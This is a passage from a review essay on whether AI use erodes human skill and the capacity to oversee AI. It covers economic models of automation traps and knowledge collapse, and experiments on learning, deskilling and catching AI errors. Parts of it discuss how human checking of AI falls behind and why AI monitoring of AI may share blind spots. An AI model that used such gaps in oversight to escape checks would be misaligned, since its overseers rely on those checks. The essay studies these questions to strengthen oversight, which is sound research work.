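$$a = 1 - \frac{\varphi}{\bar\varphi},$$

where $\bar\varphi$ is the economy's learning capacity, the rate at which people would learn without any automation. The amount of automation that firms want, given the wages that go with that learning rate, is

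$$a = \frac{1}{\bar\varepsilon}\ln\!\left(1-\frac{\varphi}{\chi}\right) - \ln \bar q.$$

Here $\chi$ is the rate at which people leave the workforce, $\bar\varepsilon$ measures how steeply AI's productivity falls from easy tasks to hard ones, and $\bar q$ is a rescaled price of AI. In both equations, faster learning goes with less automation. One is a straight line and the other a curve, so they can cross twice.

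For example, suppose that learning capacity is 1.5 times the exit rate, $\bar\varepsilon$ is 3, $\ln\bar q$ is −0.95 and the elasticity of demand is 4. These values are made up, apart from the elasticity, which comes from the paper's numerical example. Setting total value added in the high-learning equilibrium to 100, the equations give:

| | High learning | Low learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, as a share of the exit rate | 0.73 | 0.17 |
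| Tasks done by AI | 81% | 97% |
| Skill on becoming a manager (new worker = 1) | 3.4 | 1.02 |
| Pay of workers and managers | 68.9 | 29.5 |
| Profits | 31.1 | 57.7 |
| Total value added | 100 | 87.2 |

In this example, a new worker's starting wage is about a third higher in the low-learning equilibrium, but her expected lifetime pay is 57% lower. Firms do better in that equilibrium. In the fuller version that Afrouzi and colleagues solve by computer, profits are almost the same in both equilibria and workers bear nearly all of the loss. In both versions, firms would have little reason to leave the low-learning equilibrium even if they could all agree to. In the checking game between firms and workers, by contrast, both sides gain from leaving the low-skill outcome.

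### Why cheaper AI can help or harm

If the price of AI falls by 2.2% in the example, the learning rate in the high-learning equilibrium rises from 0.73 to 0.77 times the exit rate. In the low-learning equilibrium, it falls from 0.17 to 0.06. Once the price has fallen by 3.7%, the low-learning equilibrium becomes one in which AI does everything and nobody learns.

In the low-learning equilibrium, cheaper AI takes over more of the tasks people could have learned from. The explanation for the high-learning equilibrium depends on the version of the model. In the simplified version, faster learning lowers workers' wages so much that firms automate less after AI becomes cheaper, which seems unlikely in practice. In the fuller version, firms automate more in both equilibria, but in the high-learning one skilled managers also use cheap AI to create tasks faster than AI takes them over. That version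 is more plausible, although Afrouzi and colleagues chose its parameters rather than estimating them from data.

The number of equilibria depends partly on learning capacity. If learning capacity exceeds the exit rate, there is no equilibrium without automation, because people would learn so fast that no one would want to become a manager. Equilibria with automation then come in pairs, except at one AI price where the two coincide. If AI is too expensive, there may be no stationary equilibrium.

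When learning capacity is below the exit rate, there is often only one equilibrium at each price of AI, and firms move gradually from no automation to full automation as the price falls. But several equilibria are still possible. If capacity is half the exit rate and $\bar\varepsilon$ is between about 0.69 and 1, some prices allow one equilibrium without automation and two with it. The paper's numerical example also has two equilibria, although its learning capacity is 0.006 by the simplified formula and its exit rate is 0.01. The formula does not strictly apply there because the example includes discounting and lets AI help managers.

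An economy in either equilibrium stays there if nothing disturbs it, but that does not make the equilibrium stable. As a rough test, suppose firms choose how much to automate based on the current learning rate, and learning then adjusts. If the learning rate in the example slips from 0.73 to 0.70, it then falls to 0.68, 0.64 and 0.59, and continues down to 0.17. Under this rule, the high-learning equilibrium is the tipping point and only the low-learning one is stable. Workers and firms that look ahead might behave differently. Afrouzi and colleagues compare stationary states, so their results show that two equilibria can exist, but not that both are stable.

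### Taxing one use of AI and subsidising the other

Afrouzi and colleagues find that the best policy in their model combines a tax on profits from automated tasks with a subsidy for the cost of maintaining the range of tasks. Both have the same rate,

$$T = 1-(1-\kappa)^{\eta-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the elasticity of demand and $\kappa$ is the discount that a planner would apply to workers' wages because their work also produces learning. If $\kappa$ is 5% and $\eta$ is 4, the rate is about 14%. It is highest when the economy is closest to the low-learning trap.

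A tax on every use of AI would work less well because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create tasks. A wage subsidy would reduce automation and encourage new tasks, but it would also lead firms to produce too much in each task that workers do. Even the best combination of taxes and subsidies may not get an economy out of the trap, because Afrouzi and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium under that policy gives the best outcome. Their proof does not rule out a worse equilibrium under the same policy.

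### When AI learns from the people who use it

Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, describes another harm from heavy AI use. AI systems learn partly from records of what people do. A worker who relies on her own judgement adds new information to those records, while someone who delegates mostly repeats information the AI already has. Nobody pays her for good data or charges her for poor data, so she uses AI more than is best for the economy.

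Skill in this model is the precision with which a worker can judge changing conditions, such as the best business strategy. Because conditions change, old knowledge loses value. If $\gamma$ is a worker's skill now and $s$ is the information she gains from a period of work, her skill $\gamma'$ in the next period follows

$$\frac{1}{\gamma'} = \frac{\rho^2}{\gamma+s} + v,$$

where $\rho$ is the persistence of conditions and $v$ is the size of new changes. With made-up values of 0.95 for $\rho$ and 0.01 for $v$, a worker with a skill of 20 who learns 5 from doing her own work improves to 21.7. If she delegates and learns only 1, her skill falls to 18.9.

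Skilled workers also learn more from each task, so small differences can grow. Below a certain level of skill, the rest of a career is too short for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort, and workers rely on AI permanently. Those above it keep working and become experts. Cai also tests a version in which moderate AI use speeds up learning, and the trap remains as long as full delegation slows learning down.

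Cai chooses the model's parameters to match pre-AI wage growth over careers and staff turnover, as well as early evidence on AI use and learning. Cai then compares a free market with a hypothetical planner who sets every worker's AI use to maximise total welfare. The comparison is made both for new workers who arrive with varied skills and for new workers who all start at the lowest level, as recent graduates might.

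| | Varied starting skills | Lowest starting skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI use, market | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Average AI use, planner | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Average skill, market | 20.3 | 16.8 |
| Average skill, planner | 23.8 | 21.7 |
| Improvement in data quality | 27% | 51% |
| Long-run gain in lifetime welfare | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| Gain including the transition | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the gain disappears once Cai includes the transition, because output falls while workers rebuild their skills. The planner also values a benefit 20 periods away at 44% of its size. The case with the larger long-run gain has the smaller overall gain, presumably because more workers have to rebuild their skills. These results support preventing skill loss more strongly than reversing it, since an economy that had kept its skills would avoid much of this lost output.

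The planner does not eliminate the low-skill group. Workers with the least skill would take so long to recover that the planner lets them keep relying on AI and focuses on workers with mid-level skill, who gain most from learning. The low-skill outcome is therefore partly a market failure and partly a result of slow learning and finite careers.

The two stable states in this model are states of individual workers. For each pattern of entry, Cai reports only one economy-wide outcome, in which skilled and unskilled workers coexist.

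Cai finds that when all workers start at the lowest skill, the problem gets worse as AI gets better at learning from data. Better processing cannot recover information that workers never produced. If AI processes data 20 times as efficiently, average AI use in the market rises from 0.88 to 0.99, and the planner's preferred level rises from 0.39 to 0.61. The welfare gain per period from intervention grows from 12.3% to 36.6%, before counting the transition.

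This argument holds only if AI depends on fresh human data. Cai accepts that the argument is weaker where an AI can check its own results objectively, as in games or formal mathematics. It is stronger for legal or strategic advice, where results arrive late and people may disagree about whether they are good.

### When private effort supports public knowledge

A software engineer who diagnoses a rare fault benefits mainly by repairing her own system. If she writes up the solution, other people benefit too. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study what happens when AI removes the reason to make the diagnosis.

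Good decisions in the model require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who make an effort learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. AI gives advice only about the specific case, so better advice reduces effort. More general knowledge increases effort, because people who understand the subject gain more from studying their own case.

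Each generation inherits a stock of general knowledge $X_t$, which changes according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t+\lambda I e_t}+\Sigma^2.$$

In this equation, $e_t$ is each person's effort, $\lambda$ is how much effort adds to general knowledge, $I$ is the number of people who share what they learn, and $\Sigma^2$ is how quickly changes in the world make knowledge outdated. A generation therefore has to keep learning just to maintain the knowledge it inherited.

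A small stock of knowledge recovers if the elasticity of effort is below 4 and disappears if it is above 4. This elasticity measures how strongly people reduce their effort when it brings them less. If a very small stock halves, a quarter of the previous effort is enough to maintain it at its new level. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half of their previous effort, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, so the stock disappears.

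If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge gradually and there is only one stable state. If it is above 4, the economy can be bistable, with one stable state of high knowledge and another with none. More accurate AI raises the tipping point between them. Beyond a critical accuracy, the high-knowledge state no longer exists and knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. Acemoglu and colleagues prove these results under their model's assumptions.

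An elasticity of 4 requires people to respond strongly to incentives. If the return to learning fell by 10%, they would reduce their effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues expect lower values in professions such as medicine, where people must complete years of training whatever AI can do, but they do not estimate the elasticity for any occupation.

### How accurate should AI be?

In this model, somewhat accurate AI can improve welfare, while very accurate AI eventually reduces it. At first, the benefit of better advice outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Later improvements add little to decisions that are already good, but continue to discourage learning. Under a technical condition on how much people know about their own case beforehand, a single level of AI accuracy maximizes welfare.

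That best accuracy may be close to the critical accuracy, at which collapse occurs. In the model, effort $e$ has disutility $e^\alpha/\alpha$, so the elasticity is $1/(\alpha-1)$. In very large communities, the best accuracy is $1/\alpha$ times the critical accuracy. An elasticity above 4 requires $\alpha$ to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the critical one. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy would need good estimates of both accuracies.

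Acemoglu and colleagues propose suspending AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, and then permanently limiting its accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a short summary of the research, calls this policy necessary in general. In the original paper, however, the suspension is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge is still high, and the limit has no effect if AI is less accurate than the best level.

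The proof also assumes that the stock of knowledge is still above the tipping point that would apply without AI. If knowledge had already fallen below that point, even a permanent ban would not restore it. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during a suspension of any finite length do not affect their calculation. This choice can matter a lot, since most of the planner's gain in Cai's results disappears once the transition is counted.

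Sharing knowledge more widely always helps in the basic model, and it does not require anyone to make AI worse. But it has diminishing returns. In large communities, the critical accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of people who share what they learn, so going from 1,000 people to 1,000,000 would only roughly double the accuracy the community could withstand.

### How convincing is knowledge collapse?

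In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider the lack of an estimate for effort elasticity the most important gap in the argument. This objection is persuasive because the elasticity determines whether there is a trap at all, and it probably varies a lot between occupations. Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating how public contributions change as teams adopt AI at different times, but warn that this would not directly measure the elasticity in the model.

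They also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in extensions to their model. If AI adds general knowledge at a fixed rate, knowledge in the collapsed state is low rather than zero, and more accurate advice still reduces the total amount of general knowledge. If better AI also makes it easier to pool what people know, the main result holds as long as this effect does not grow too quickly. Neither extension covers AI that makes more discoveries of its own as its advice improves. In that case, general knowledge could rise even while people learned less.

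Kallel and El Louadi describe a further loop in which the loss of general knowledge makes AI's advice less reliable. They treat this as the most distinctive prediction of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but that formal model holds the accuracy of advice fixed. The loop belongs to Cai's model, in which workers' choices affect the quality of AI. Evidence that AI advice was not getting worse would therefore count against Cai's mechanism, but the mechanism in Acemoglu and colleagues' model could still operate.

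Their remaining objections are weaker. They argue that fixed categories of knowledge leave out new forms of expertise that people may develop with AI. This is true, but it does not show that the new expertise would make up for the loss. They also point to earlier fears about writing and printing, but accept that AI may differ because it can replace reasoning itself. They doubt limiting accuracy on practical grounds, since no developer wants to make its own product worse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model treats each generation as a group of identical people and leaves out older people who overlap with the young. Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability.

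The total collapse also depends on the assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. This seems too strong for some decisions, since a patient can benefit from the right medicine without knowing how it works. If advice kept some value without general knowledge, a society lacking that knowledge would still gain something from AI.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the idea that people share less when AI solves their problem. But some of the reasoning people used to post there may have moved to private chats and company documents, and fewer questions don't necessarily mean that programmers know less.

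### What people can afford to check

The models so far concern expertise in general. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, deals directly with checking. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result, and divides work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
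| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The paper argues that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the results within seconds. Longer and more complex tasks are harder to check, so more work enters the Runaway Risk Zone as AI becomes able to do them cheaply.

Checking can fall behind even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose a firm's reviewers have 1,000 hours a month and need half an hour for each document. They can check all 2,000 documents the firm's AI produces each month. If cheaper AI leads the firm to produce 20,000, the same reviewers can check only 10%. A shortage of checking is therefore not in itself evidence of a low-skill equilibrium.

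Catalini, Hui and Wu add two ways checking skill could decline. One is the *Missing Junior Loop*, the loss of junior work as training. The other is the *Codifier's Curse*, in which experts turn their experience into data that can train their replacements. Catalini, Hui and Wu also describe a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which a firm that uses AI without supervision keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm from hidden errors.

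Some of the paper's conclusions go beyond its formal argument. The paper assumes that computing power and accumulated knowledge drive the cost of automation down exponentially, while limits on human time keep the cost of checking high. These assumptions lead almost directly to a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. The argument does not establish how quickly the gap will grow, or whether better tools could reduce the cost of checking enough to close it.

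The paper also lists the instability of human oversight among its results. The mechanisms behind it are plausible, but their sizes have to be measured. The claim that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months is a forecast, and so is the "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows rapidly but much of it fails to do what people wanted. In the paper, society avoids this outcome by expanding its capacity to check output, so the good and bad futures differ in how much people invest in checking. This is a weaker claim than saying that an economy could settle into either of two stable states under the same conditions.

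Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that AI systems used to check other AI systems may share their blind spots and create false confidence. They instead want governments to make firms liable for the risks they impose on others, treat verification tools and data as public goods, and widen access to simulated practice. These policies would address the harm from errors directly, whereas a tax on automation would also affect uses of AI that people check well.

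### Different externalities call for different policies

| | Cost or benefit that users ignore | Skill in the model | Two stable states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrouzi and colleagues | Other workers' chances to learn | General expertise | Two equilibria, but stability not established |
| Cai | Quality of the data that AI learns from | General expertise | Yes, for individual workers |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | General knowledge available to others | General knowledge | Yes, if effort is elastic enough and AI is not too accurate |
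| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Costs of unchecked errors | Checking skill | Describes a drift towards weak oversight |

The policies can conflict. Limiting the accuracy of all AI would preserve learning in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but in Afrouzi and colleagues' model it could prevent managers from using AI to create the tasks beginners learn from. Coordination failure can also arise without any loss of skill. In *The Reverse Big Push*, automation reduces consumer demand, and the remedy combines a lasting incentive to keep workers with temporary support to get the economy past its tipping point.

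None of the three models of general expertise includes a worker whose job is to check AI's work. Adding one could weaken the traps, as it could in the models of lost practice. In Afrouzi and colleagues' learning equation, workers learn nothing from an automated task. If they learned a tenth as much from checking a task as from doing it, workers who checked everything would still learn at $0.1\,\delta f$ when AI did all the tasks, so learning would slow but not stop. In Cai's model, a checker who corrected the AI would also add new information to the data.

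## Does using AI weaken the ability to check it?

Experiments and clinical studies could replace the illustrative numbers in the models above with real ones. Some test how well people learn a new skill with AI, some test how well people do a familiar task once the AI is gone, and some count the errors people catch in AI output. Only the last kind measures checking skill directly. The first two kinds are relevant to the extent that people need the same knowledge to do a task and to check it.

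### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of Python code for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. A random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution to both tasks. The other half had only the instructions and some examples. Everyone had at most 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

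The programmers who had used AI scored lower on the quiz. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, but the gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. That gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI beat about 77% of those who had it. The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes on average compared with 25. That difference could easily be chance, although four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task.

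This quiz comes closer to measuring the ability to check code than most tests of learning do, because Shen and Tamkin designed it around what a supervisor of AI-written code needs to know. People had to find errors, work out what a piece of code does and explain concepts, but they did not have to write code. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the tasks, in which both groups read plenty of code but the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned this breakdown, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the worry in *Managing the Human Fallback* that a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from.

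Averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| What they did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
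| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. Caosun and Aral cite the study as showing that engaged users still learned less than people without AI, but these scores don't support that. The scores also don't show that engagement protects people, because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

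The four people who used the AI as a checker scored lowest. A sample of four proves very little, but the result is relevant to firms that have one AI review another's work. People seem to build checking skill by diagnosing faults, and these participants left that to the AI.

### Two versions of the same AI in a school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. In each session, a teacher taught a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised and then sat an exam on similar problems without any help. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which followed teachers' instructions to give hints rather than answers.

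| | Practice grades, compared with the textbook group | Exam grades, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The ordinary version harmed learning and the tutoring version didn't, but it is less clear why. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution to every problem, while GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026), a news report that includes an interview with one of the researchers. Most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, right or wrong. They might have done worse in the exam because they skipped the thinking or because they had practised mistakes, and GPT Tutor removed both causes. A current model would make far fewer errors in school mathematics, so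 this experiment may overstate the harm that ordinary chatbots do now, although pupils who copy correct answers would still miss the practice.

The copying is also evidence that an AI can be effectively unsupervised when the person meant to check it is a beginner. These pupils had just had a lesson on the topic, and many of them still copied the AI's answers, which were wrong about half the time.

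Pupils who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice but no better in the exam, so anyone who judged them by their assisted work would have badly overestimated what they knew. The pupils also misjudged how much they had learned. Dolan reports that those with GPT Base believed they had learned as much as everyone else, and that those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better.

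Both experiments tested people soon after they had used the AI. A randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), which Caosun and Aral cite, tested undergraduates 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used ChatGPT remembered significantly less of the material than those who had studied without it, so the gap in learning apparently does not close by itself within six weeks.

### Studies in which AI helped people learn

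Other experiments found that people can learn from AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by 1.85%. Hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from ChatGPT's. The comparison with no help is an easy one for the AI, because the textbook group in Bastani and colleagues' study had a teacher's lesson and their notes. Still, the study shows that people can learn from AI explanations given as hints.

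*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reaches a similar conclusion about disadvantaged students who were doing badly at school. They worked with an AI mentor that was instructed to ask about strategy and not to supply answers. The study concludes that this design can help students manage their own learning, and it calls for longer follow-up. Together with the GPT Tutor results, this makes it hard to claim that AI use in itself damages skill. The effect seems to depend more on what the AI does for the learner than on whether she uses it.

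The effect of AI on learning also shows little sign of changing with longer use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, or between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. But studies of different lengths also differ in many other ways, and finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists.

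AI often helps weaker workers catch up in what they produce, a pattern Shen and Tamkin found in earlier research on call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing. (Among small business owners in Kenya, however, AI advice helped the strong performers and hurt the weak ones.) But this better output doesn't necessarily reflect greater skill. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study in which consultants without technical training did data-science tasks better with AI, but lost the advantage as soon as they lost access. In Caosun and Aral's model, a tool that helps novices most is the kind that can permanently split a workforce into experts and dependants. So when AI helps weaker workers catch up, their productivity rises but their skill may suffer.

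### Did doctors lose the ability to find polyps?

The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens a skill people already have comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from before and after clinics introduced the software. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

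In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats this finding as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after difference could have other explanations. Without data from similar clinics that never adopted the software, nobody can tell what would have happened without it. If doctors reserved the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the colonoscopies without it would have found fewer, regardless of the doctors' skill.

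A Norwegian trial later tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

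| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. Its margin of error for them allows for a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. A lasting loss as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported would be just outside that range, but a somewhat smaller one would fit the data. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to using it, and doctors who didn't rely on it would be unlikely to lose much skill because of it.

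The less experienced doctors clearly used the software, but their results are hard to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and the apparent rise in the group's detection rate from 31.9% to 36.3% comes mostly from this change in who did the procedures. Among the four who did at least 80, the rate was about 37% before and 39% after. The final phase also came about 17 months after the first on average, so further practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues partly answer this by citing a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped improving after about 300 procedures.

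The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the software in their other colonoscopies, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them once they no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may fade once doctors work unaided again. They mention an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the marker could search less thoroughly on the days without it and return to her old habit within weeks. In that case, the decline would reflect effort or habit more than skill. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held up over three years after the software arrived, although doctors' growing experience makes this result hard to interpret too.

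Whether a decline in skill is temporary or lasting is crucial in the models of lost practice. In Lambiotte's model, fast relearning makes it easier for a population to give up AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their unaided colonoscopies about four months after the ones with AI, on average. If they had lost any skill, they had mostly regained it by then, and a profession that is willing to wait can't easily get stuck in a low-skill state when skill returns within months.

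### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on how people work just after losing access to AI. Adults recruited online solved problems for 10 to 15 minutes, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on answering correctly.

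| | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment gives a better estimate for fractions because everyone first took a short test without AI, and the researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, which is a fifth of a standard deviation.

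People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, but the AI group had missed some practice and was also less willing to try. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. If they had skipped as rarely as the others and solved the extra problems at the same rate, the gap in the overall share of problems solved would have been about two fifths smaller. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first experiment and the reading task, but not in the second experiment.

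As in Shen and Tamkin's study, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly done this, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI, and the few who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. The groups had scored about equally on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions and could have missed differences between them.

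Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels like more effort, which makes people more tempted to ask the AI again. This loop would reinforce itself even if people lost no skill. It would matter for oversight because careful checking is slow and has few rewards. But the experiments tested people immediately after they used AI, and the reluctance may have worn off within hours. Stakes might also matter, since a reviewer whose name is on the result has more reason to persist than an online participant paid a flat fee.

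### A year in a cancer clinic

Studies in real workplaces cover longer exposure to AI but have poorer measurement. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff for a year at a North American hospital group that had begun to use AI to plan radiation treatment. The AI drafts a plan for how much radiation should reach the tumour and the organs around it, and clinicians review and adjust it. This is the kind of supervised deployment that models of oversight describe, and mistakes in it are irreversible.

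At first, planning became 15% faster, the plans scored better on the usual measures, and staff reported more confidence. After some months, though, people began to describe what Ehsan and colleagues call "intuition rust". One specialist admitted, "I approve too quickly". Another clinician accepted suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them.

Caosun and Aral overstate this study when they cite it as evidence that the decline of expertise is "already visible in longitudinal data". Ehsan and colleagues interviewed staff, ran workshops and listened to them think aloud as they worked. These methods record what people notice about themselves but do not test what they can do. Such impressions can be quite wrong, as the Turkish pupils' were, although the pupils overlooked a loss rather than imagined one. The clinicians also worried about being sidelined by AI, which may have influenced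 what they said.

Even so, the study is valuable because the clinicians were talking about checking. The person who said "I approve too quickly" was describing a drop in effort, and presumably still had the skill to do better. When staff asked for a way to judge the AI's suggestions, Ehsan and colleagues added a display showing which coworkers had made which decisions on a plan, and why. Such a display could get clinicians to put more effort into checking, but it could not restore judgement they had actually lost.

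### Catching the AI's errors

The direct way to measure checking is to give people AI output that contains known errors and see how many they catch. Sánchez's review covers several such studies in medicine. In experiments with people who read medical images, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In a randomised trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in how such systems work. Sánchez rates this evidence as limited because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses. Physicians without the training might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless.

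In these results, readers who do well alone but badly after a wrong suggestion have the unaided skill but still fail as checkers, because the suggestion interferes with their judgment. The models mostly omit this problem. Preserving people's ability to do the work is therefore not enough to preserve oversight.

Neither experience nor training reliably stops people from deferring to a machine, according to decades of research on automated aids in aviation and medical monitoring summarised by Caosun and Aral. They also cite a study of programmers in which the effect of experience depended on the tool. Less experienced programmers accepted more suggestions from AI that completes lines of code as people type, while more experienced programmers accepted more from AI agents that carry out whole tasks, and their results were closer to what they wanted. A high acceptance rate can thus mean careless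 checking or well-chosen instructions, and a firm that tracks only approvals can't tell which.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject output that is right. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many of these physicians would have scored higher by copying the AI's answer. An employer who saw these scores might reasonably conclude that the human check was adding errors. But written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from meeting a patient, so the AI's lead may be smaller in practice.

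In breast-cancer screening, by contrast, supervision worked well. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women compared the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan, with AI-supported reading. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. This is some of the strongest evidence in Sánchez's review, and it shows that people with AI can do better than people alone. But the lighter reading load also means that radiologists get 44% less practice, and the trial outcomes Sánchez reports don't include how well they read scans without AI afterwards.

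That omission is typical of the error-detection studies in the review, which measure how well people check at one moment. To show that AI use *weakens* checking, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a long period of use, or compare people who use AI different amounts but are otherwise alike. Shen and Tamkin's study comes closest because it includes debugging questions, but its participants had less than an hour to learn the skill.

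### The numbers that the models still lack

None of the experiments lasts long enough to distinguish between the models of Frigerio and colleagues and of Lambiotte, which differ on whether skill levels off or keeps falling towards zero. Suppose a reviewer has lost a fifth of her skill after six months of heavy AI use. She may stay at 80%, or she may keep losing a fifth of what remains every six months, which would leave about 26% after three years. A single test at six months would give the same result in both cases.

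Rates of relearning are also missing. Caosun and Aral's main model uses a single rate for learning and forgetting, which is convenient but not based on measurement. They note that their qualitative results hold if the rates differ, but the trap would last much longer for a profession that forgets in a year and relearns in ten than for one that relearns in a month. Researchers could measure relearning by taking AI away from long-term users and testing them every few weeks. The Norwegian trial removed the software but reports only a single average for the whole period afterwards.

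Long trials will be difficult to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Keeping professionals away from AI for a year would be harder still. Existing records are a poor substitute. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compared students' marks on assignments for which they could use AI with their marks in supervised exams without it. The assignment marks were much higher, but the gap could not be attributed to AI because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes.

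A study of error detection also needs many errors. To distinguish a group that catches 80% of errors from one that catches 70%, researchers need roughly 300 errors per group by the usual statistical standards. If the AI errs in 1% of tasks, each group would have to review 30,000 tasks to see 300 errors. Researchers therefore have to plant errors, and these may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own.

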